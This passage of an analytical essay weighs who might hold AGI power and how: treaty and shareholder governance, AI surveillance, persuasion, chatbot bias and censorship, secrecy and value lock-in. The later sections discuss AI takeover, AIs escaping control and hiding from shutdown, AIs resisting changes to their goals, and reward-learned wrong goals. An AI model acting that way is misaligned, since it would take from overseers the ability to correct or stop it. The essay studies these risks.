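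Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Shares in the project would determine votes:

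| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. The United States might have two thirds of the votes by itself. Only countries could vote, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two thirds.

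A government that wanted to seize the project would ignore the voting rules. Forethought therefore proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. But members have to unlock the weights to use the model, so an American government could wait until they do, disable the kill switches on its own territory and keep running the model there. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

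The charter would be temporary, because people should be able to design a better government later with the help of advanced AI. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, since the United States accepted a smaller share. But everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. A country with a growing lead would have less reason to give up its majority.

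Five years is also a long time in an intelligence explosion. If research ran ten times faster, the interim board would govern through 50 years of ordinary progress. A shorter term would fit the purpose better, but it would leave less time to negotiate.

### Shares that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe products. It would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Much of this already exists, so it could begin sooner than a treaty organisation.

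The companies' managers and shareholders would decide what to build and sell, within limits set by the host government. Other governments could buy voting shares, regulate AI in their own markets and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

In Bostrom's illustrative example, share classes carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share, and founders could get the most powerful class. Control could then differ greatly from ownership. If founders held 1 percent of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes.

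Bostrom argues that this model would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. The comparison uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, while Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is modest, and with unequal voting rights between classes of shares, it is a poor measure of who would have control. Sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of poor people, but nothing would require them to.

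The host government might also break its promises. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares and defend the company to protect their investment. Kill switches that shut down data centres unless enough countries kept sending an approval signal could also help. But a government can put heavy pressure on a company without confiscating shares, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

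A fast takeoff would make the promises harder to keep. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company or form a public-private partnership with it. The company would become less independent as officials became more involved.

Bostrom intends the open investment model for the period before full superintelligence, and expects that people may need to rethink government entirely once superintelligence arrives. The model therefore has no special rule for what a company should do with a decisive strategic advantage. The Intelsat model handles this better because it gives foreign governments a formal veto over the most important decisions, while open investment spreads the profits better. Neither would stop a rival from building its own AGI, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from launching a competing satellite system.

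### Several powers, none of them dominant

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a hopeful scenario for a world with several powers. The leading countries deter each other with threats of sabotage and remain almost equally strong until they agree on a treaty. Superintelligent systems that have been shown to obey the treaty then enforce it, so no country can ever conquer a large part of the world. If nobody could break or overturn the treaty, the countries would have created, by consent, something close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

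RAND's scenarios are more dangerous. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China have roughly equal AGI and compete for influence, while their automated ships, aircraft and submarines operate near each other around Taiwan. An accident or misjudgement could start a war. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but inspections are patchy and both countries secretly keep working on it. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI becomes cheap enough for companies, criminals and political radicals to build their own, so there is no balance between states.

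A balance of power is most dangerous when one country thinks the balance is about to end. In Pavel and colleagues' scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that an American lead in AI will leave it permanently weaker, and considers taking Taiwan by force. They compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 while under American sanctions. But China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which they note might make it more cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, which would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

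Equal strength at one moment is therefore not enough for peace. Each country also has to believe that its rival won't pull ahead, which is hard if a few months' lead can become overwhelming. A balance would be more stable if AI progress slowed, technology spread quickly between rivals, or defence were much easier than attack.

Lasting peace among equally strong autocracies could still be bad for most people if, as Amodei warned, each crushed all opposition at home. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that a world divided among five dictators is only 0.7 orders of magnitude better than a world with one.

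Another reason five dictators would still be better than one is that a badly run bloc might fall behind its rivals, and some of its people might escape. Bostrom thinks a bad singleton would lack such correctives. They would be weak if robots guarded every border and every bloc was a dictatorship. Even one free bloc would help a good deal, because it could take in refugees and show people elsewhere that they could live differently.

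### Countries outside the race

Most governments will have no AGI project of their own. Writers on AI often call the richer or larger of these countries "middle powers", although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition. The group usually includes Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that countries fail to coordinate and that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI. In that scenario, the superpowers race until they fight a major war, they lose control of their AI, or one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, while middle powers are unlikely to catch up and can't force the superpowers to stop.

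A middle power could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If these three outcomes were independent and each had an even chance, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even if it succeeded, the middle power would depend entirely on the superpower's goodwill and have no recourse if its sovereignty were violated.

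Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* presents four reasonable strategies. A country can align fully with one superpower in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs, specialise in part of the AI supply chain, pool its efforts with other countries, or use AI from several suppliers. Aligning makes sense if AI remains an important but ordinary technology, but it is a much worse bargain if the superpower might gain a decisive strategic advantage, because no one could enforce the guarantees once it did.

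Middle powers may have more influence if progress is slow. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, argues that countries without frontier models still do much to determine how AI affects people's lives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says many of these countries hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it, but doubts that they can become independent if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and energy. Even if progress is slow, these countries would lose much of their bargaining power if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

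The Intelsat-style project would give outsiders benefits but very little control. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, some of the profits, and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Ten percent of the shares would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Indonesia, with about 3.5 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.2 percent of the shares. A seat on the board would require more than 1 percent of the investment.

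Countries that make essential equipment could ask for more. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies agree on terms before approaching the United States. It imagines them threatening to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or sell them to China instead. They would have to act early. The Netherlands has leverage because nobody else can make ASML's most advanced machines, but it would lose that leverage if an American AGI learned to design and build replacements.

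## How each holder could control information

AI could strengthen a holder's power to hide what it can do, to find out what other people say and do, and to shape what they believe. Hiding its progress might let a holder avoid bargaining with others. The Dutch, for example, could use their leverage in time only if they knew how close the Americans were to an AGI that could replace ASML's machines. A holder can have one of these powers without the others. A police state may watch everybody but persuade hardly anyone, and an AI company with no police force may influence hundreds of millions of users.

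### Surveillance without the watchers

Governments have always needed people to read or listen to what their surveillance collects. If a government recorded an hour of conversation a day from each of a million people, it would need 125,000 officers working eight-hour days to listen to all of it, or one for every eight people. Governments have therefore had to watch a few suspects closely and most people very little. AI that understands speech removes this limit, because listening to more conversations then takes only more computing power.

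Amodei thinks powerful AI might be able to list everyone who disagrees with the government on some issue, including people who have never said so, and find groups of disloyal citizens before they grow. Nobody has shown that AI can do this reliably, but a government that didn't mind punishing innocent people could still use a fairly inaccurate list.

The best measurements of what AI surveillance has already done come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which include about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

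When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and their purchases of cameras rose by about 0.4. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented protests, because police buy most where they expect most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how common protests are but which police can't control. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less in prefectures with more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and by at least half if the police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone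 made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise and misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the calculation. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But their data end in 2020, before AI could make sense of ordinary conversation, so their results probably understate what a government could do now. They also found that companies produced about ten more software products in the two years after winning their first contract from police in a troubled area, so repression can help pay for better AI.

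Democratic governments face more legal limits, though these have gaps. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record everything people say in public places, such as on street corners, without violating the Constitution. This gap mattered little while nobody could sort through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He favours new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

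| Holder | What it already has for surveillance | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whatever its users tell its chatbots | Privacy law, customers who can leave, and no police to act on what it learns |
| Democratic government | Police, intelligence agencies and the power to demand records | Courts and elections, which protect foreigners poorly |
| Chinese state | Cameras, facial recognition and companies that must cooperate | Few laws; mainly a shortage of chips and its reliance on officials |
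| Coalition | The intelligence services of all its members | The courts of each member, and distrust between them |

A coalition's restraints could be weaker than they look. If the law stopped one member from spying on its own citizens, another member might spy on them and share the results.

### How persuasive chatbots are

A holder that could change people's minds would have less need to watch them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Opinions moved by 8.3 points on average when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

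Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. A small, freely available model improved from about 6 points to 9 when its replies were chosen by a second model that had learned from earlier conversations what changes minds. That made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A country or company well behind in AI could therefore still run effective propaganda. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

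AI can now beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, which suggests that it won by writing more. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

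When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If one person in ten had such a conversation, the country's average opinion would differ by only about 0.2 points after the same interval. Conversations in the experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and it would be hard to get people to argue about politics with a machine for that long without paying them.

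Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A holder that wanted votes or obedience would have to test for those directly.

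Amodei worries about an AI companion that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions, which these experiments don't test. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than one point. That is mild evidence against his fear, but the models knew only a few facts about each person and talked to them for about nine minutes. The effects might last much longer if the conversations never stopped.

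### When a chatbot shares its owner's views

If both sides in a political contest use the same AI, its supplier can influence the result by deciding what the AI will argue for. A supplier can also affect the answers people get when they aren't expecting persuasion.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reported that it sometimes looked up Musk's position online before giving an opinion. xAI admitted this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), and explained that when users asked what Grok "thought", the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026)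 reproduces an instruction xAI added that week, which told Grok that its answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

According to xAI, nobody had told Grok to follow Musk. But the episode showed how easily an owner could give such an order, since a few lines of text changed the answers for every user. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) mentions a more deliberate case, in which xAI's head of engineering said somebody had altered Grok's instructions to exclude sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

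Outsiders noticed both of those changes, but they might miss a subtler bias. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of the companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the other companies. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale from 0 for no favouritism to 1 for complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. Nobody could detect a bias of that size from a few conversations, and the experiment doesn't show whether any company intended it.

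A chatbot can also treat users differently depending on their politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users with randomly assigned political views held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT tended to agree with the user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, although the earlier Grok 3 had agreed with both. An audit that measured only Grok's average position would have missed the change. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whatever the user believed.

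### Censorship in Chinese models

China's government can regulate AI's political content itself rather than leave it to company owners. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment and register their services before offering them to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

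*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of them, and the others refused less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

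Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference, because models that learn from a censored internet might know less about these subjects, and some companies might be more cautious. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed only the country in a political request and found that Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional, which general caution wouldn't explain. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. For ten of the nineteen models tested, the gap was less than ten percentage points.

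Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused requests that would help people organise more often than requests that only involved criticism, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Singh argues that people join a coup when they expect others to join. If the same is true of other challenges to a government, these refusals make sense, because a government can prevent a challenge by stopping its opponents from finding each other, without having to change their minds.

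More advanced models are not necessarily harder to censor. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models it covered failed a test about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did worse than an older DeepSeek model. In its reasoning, R1 wrote that it "must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". The test had only ten questions in each language, so the exact scores mean little.

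Beijing also influences models it doesn't regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then gave an American model extra training on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it in Chinese about China's government, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

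The problem extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that commercial chatbots described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, but the training experiment suggests a possible cause. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that American models also differed from one another in how they assessed political figures, and state censorship cannot explain those differences.

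### How far this is from mass control

None of these studies shows a company or government controlling what a population believes. The persuasive effects mostly fade, and many of the biases are small. People can also compare one chatbot with another, or with a newspaper, but only if they have a choice. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and a single American AGI project would remove much of the choice in the United States too, even if unintentionally.

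An AI company starts with a huge audience and can change its model's answers overnight. Its main restraints are competitors and the researchers who test its products. A democratic government has no such direct control. In the United States, the First Amendment limits its power to dictate what a company's AI says, though it can pressure companies in other ways. The Chinese state can order companies to censor their models and punish those that don't. It has less control abroad, but some of the censorship may remain in Chinese models that foreign developers download. A coalition would struggle to agree on a single line of propaganda. If it did, its shared AI could spread the propaganda to every member country.

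### What a holder could hide

On October 16, 2026, an unreleased Claude model found the core of a much faster method for solving 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Most people outside the company had no way of knowing that AI could do this. But OpenAI released its own proof of a similar result on October 26, so Anthropic could not have kept the discovery secret for long. A company whose nearest rival is months behind could keep a discovery secret for longer.

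Secrecy matters more when the discovery is useful for spying. In late November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about weaknesses they did not publish. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use were separate from the lattice papers, The Record reported in December. US officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

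The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any that continued to a small team working with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

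If the companies had said nothing, very few outsiders could have known. Someone who copies encrypted messages and decodes them elsewhere leaves no trace for the victim to find. The government would have had to find the same flaws itself, spy on the companies or hear from an employee. Outside auditors might have noticed, but Reuters reported that the companies had until December 31 to hire the auditors they had promised under the White House accord. The best protection was probably that two companies had found weaknesses, since neither could be sure the other would stay quiet. That protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers if AI did the research.

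The NSA's request would have reduced the number of people who knew the secret, but it would also have given more control over it to an agency that could use it. An intelligence agency has reason to fix a weakness that threatens its own country and to keep quiet about one that exposes its rivals. Outsiders could not easily tell which it was doing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

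Governments can keep secrets for longer than companies because they can classify information and imprison people who leak it. Even if they couldn't hide a large AGI project, they might still be able to hide what its AI could do. In a democracy, some legislators and judges would probably have to know. China has no opposition party or free press to expose such a project, so its leaders would mainly have to worry about foreign spies. A coalition would be the worst at keeping secrets, since its members couldn't vote sensibly on whether to deploy an AI without knowing what it could do.

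### Which holder would gain most

The Chinese state would gain the most from surveillance. It already has the cameras, and its police can act on what the AI finds without much interference from judges. A democratic government could gain nearly as much if its courts could no longer restrain it, so gaps in legal protection, such as the one for public conversations, matter before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage.

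A company would gain most from influencing beliefs, because it already has an audience and cannot force people to obey. It would gain much more if it had no serious competitors, since users who disliked its answers would have no good alternative.

Hiding would also be a company's best option, at least while its own government could still seize its computers. An AI system that had escaped human control would have even more reason to hide, as long as people could still shut it down.

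A coalition would gain least from any of the three, because each requires members to trust one another with tools they could also use against each other. A president allied with the head of the leading AI company would have the state's police and access to the company's users. The people best placed to expose either leader would be working for the other.

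## Whose values would become permanent

A holder that could watch its subjects and shape what they believe might rule for a very long time, but its values could still change. Value lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which one set of values governs the future and argument, revolt or competition can no longer change it. The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, but within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976 it had given up much of what he stood for. The US Constitution has kept many 18th-century ideas in force as leaders come and go, but Americans have amended it 27 times. Neither country has locked in its values, because people have still been able to change them.

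Researchers disagree about how strictly to define lock-in. *What is lock-in* includes a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, who requires a singleton run by AGI whose values stay the same over time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman require only that the range of likely outcomes shrink sharply at some moment. The moment when the United States or China came to dominate the world might meet that looser definition, even if the winner's government later changed a great deal. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says the looser definition just describes strong path-dependence, meaning that the long-term future depends on which way things went early on.

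### How AI could preserve a set of goals

Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and officials reinterpreted their orders. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI could remove these obstacles, and MacAskill illustrates the method with a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever.

The dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would put the AGI in charge of the country, or build robot soldiers and police that obeyed the constitution and brought hard cases to the AGI. It would keep copies of the AGI's weights in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload an original copy to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what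 they meant.

Storing the goals is the easiest part of making them permanent. A tradition changes a little each time people pass it on, but computers can compare copies of a file and repair any that differ. Suppose there are 11 copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of damage per year, and a yearly comparison restores them all to the majority version. The chance that six or more are damaged in the same year is less than one in two billion, so the goals would very probably survive for a million years. But a war could destroy many copies at once, which is one reason the method works best without outside rivals.

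Interpreting and enforcing the goals, and checking against the copies, all depend on solved alignment, meaning the makers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If training left the original with a slightly wrong understanding of the constitution, every copy would share the error and a comparison would find nothing. The copies protect against later drift, but the system would preserve an initial mistake just as well as the intended goals. An AI that had escaped human control could also use the system to preserve its own goals, though it would have to solve alignment for any successor it built.

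Values could become permanent even if some rivals remain. MacAskill suggests that a treaty enforced by AI could become permanent, though each country would have to inspect the other's military and police AI systems well enough to know their goals, which nobody can do today. A country could also lock in its own values at home and keep them indefinitely if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer it.

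Even supporters of the idea that values could become permanent have found the evidence thin. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the blog's own earlier case for societies that last billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* makes a more careful case, but it argues only about what would be technically possible and can't show that a ruler would carry out every step correctly.

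### How early choices could last without a lock-in event

A ruler might make their power permanent without taking any single irrevocable step. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

For this to work, each period has to be safer than the one before. If the leaders faced a steady 10 percent risk of losing power in each period, they would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, and would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

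MacAskill gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Better forecasting would prevent blunders. Once people had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the existing order. Rulers might also stop dying. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

The most disturbing reason values could become permanent is that people could choose the values of new members of the population. Most new beings after AGI would probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely supported the regime and would need no surveillance. A democracy could also make its values permanent without intending any harm. If moral progress depends partly on each generation questioning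 the last, parents who made sure their children shared their morals would end it. Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent, as a zealot might by choosing never to doubt again.

People might lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state as it replaced human labour and thought, even if people could still vote and choose what to buy. The values that lasted might then be whatever kept companies and governments growing. Those values could become entrenched without anyone holding a decisive advantage, and rules designed to stop a coup would not prevent this.

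History gives little reason to expect restraint from people who could entrench their values. MacAskill's examples include the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. The American founders are a more hopeful example. Their liberal ideas have lasted in modified form for over 250 years and might last far longer if a victorious United States built them into its AI. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the long-term future will be, though that figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

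### What each holder would fix

A company would probably make permanent the document that states how its AI should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such documents and revise them. At present, customers who dislike a revision can go elsewhere, and governments can object. If the company had a decisive strategic advantage, these responses wouldn't matter much, and the most important question would be who could amend the document. An AI that accepted any change from the chief executive would preserve the chief executive's wishes, while one that refused all changes would preserve the text, including its gaps. Companies write these documents for AI that serves customers, and rules about giving users honest answers don't settle who should own land or when a government may use force.

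A democratic government might make permanent either its constitution or the wishes of whoever was in office. The constitution would usually be better, but an AI that enforced it perfectly could still do harm. The original US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prevented any amendment allowing an earlier ban. Some later progress came from new readings of the same words. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that the guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that segregated public schools violated it. An AI that had locked in the 1896 reading would have blocked the 1954 decision. MacAskill's ghosts of Madison and Hamilton would be worse still, since they would give 18th-century answers.

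An autocracy would make its ruling doctrine permanent, but China's is hard to identify. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes today's Communist Party as authoritarian but pragmatic. Its guess is that only 5 to 25 percent of the party's 100 million members are true believers. It also cites a Pew finding that 40 percent of party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. The party might therefore care more about making its monopoly on power permanent than about preserving any theory of history. Timing would also matter, since a lock-in in 1970 would have preserved Mao's campaigns and prevented the later reforms, which the essay credits with lifting a billion people out of poverty.

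A coalition would make permanent a compromise that no member would have chosen alone. MacAskill sees this as an advantage because people with different moral views can each give way on what matters less to them. But a rule that lets several members block a bad change also lets them block a good one. If the founders never replaced an interim charter, its voting shares could last as long as a dictator's orders would.

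An AI outside human control would lock in goals that nobody chose. These goals might be distorted versions of what its makers wanted, or habits that happened to help it during training.

### Whether a human dictator would be worse than an AI

Davidson questions the assumption in most writing on AI risk that an AI takeover would be the worst result in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note. He thinks today's models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, and life often still rewards it. Developers reward AI for seeming kind and honest, and they can watch its behaviour much more closely than a society can watch its members.

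The relevant comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, not between the average AI and the average person. Davidson illustrates this with two curves, a narrow one for human values and a wide one for AI values, which are harder to predict. Suppose human values average 0 on a moral scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI values are better on average.

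But Davidson then argues that whether an AI seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws and accepts correction. An AI that sincerely cared about human welfare might take over because it thought it could do more good that way. A takeover would prove that training had failed to make the AI obedient, but it would be weaker evidence that training had failed to make it kind. If obedience and kindness were completely unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 1.

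A human who seized power would also be unrepresentative of humanity. Davidson expects someone self-obsessed and ruthless, who might enjoy cruelty or want revenge, motives that developers have no reason to train into AI. He grants that a dictator might behave better once secure, since many people do bad things only to get ahead. He also worries that a person would make enormous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, though a dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

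The argument's weakest step is from today's chatbots to future AI. Davidson acknowledges that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward success more than kindness. An AI trained this way might care about tidy code, using resources well and finishing on time. If it took over, it might fill the future with activity of no value to anyone.

A critic commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one intended. In a well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong there, but the critic expects people to have more trouble recognising the mistaken goals of more advanced systems. The critic also argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than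 a human takeover to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead.

Another commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, while a dictator with advanced AI could replace them with machines that were more obedient and better company. The critic answered that survivors might still change things later, whereas extinction is final. This reply is strong if the dictator's rule could still fail. Under complete value lock-in, the survivors could not change anything, and the difference between dictatorship and extinction would depend on how well they lived.

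The critics are more convincing about extinction, because even a vicious ruler usually wants subjects, while an AI with a mistaken goal may have no use for people. Davidson is more convincing about cruelty. A human dictator could also later listen to good arguments or decide to give up power, although MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on having to justify yourself to people who disagree, and a dictator can avoid such people. An AI with the wrong goals, by contrast, would have a reason to protect them from change, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed.

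One commenter adds that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where they only just solve it with worlds where they only just fail. An AI that was almost aligned would probably keep some human values. This favours Davidson's view a little, but it offers little support if small errors in an AI's goals can lead to very different futures.

### Ruthless and fanatical leaders

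*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines what kind of person rises to power, focusing on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin, Mao and many lesser dictators seem to have had several of these traits, which may also be unusually common among business, military and political leaders. Machiavellian and narcissistic people want power more than others do, and may be better at getting it.

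Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence is weak in places. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or ideology may explain more than personality. They also give examples of people who rose to the top of autocratic systems and governed fairly well, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. These cases suggest that an autocrat's character matters, but also that nobody can count on getting a good one.

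Voters and company boards would struggle to screen out the worst candidates. Psychologists measure traits such as psychopathy mainly with interviews and questionnaires, which an intelligent person can fake. The most dangerous people have good self-control and rarely see a therapist or go to prison. People with psychopathic traits do take more risks, which might stop some of them. A reckless leader of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, lose control of the AI and end up with no advantage.

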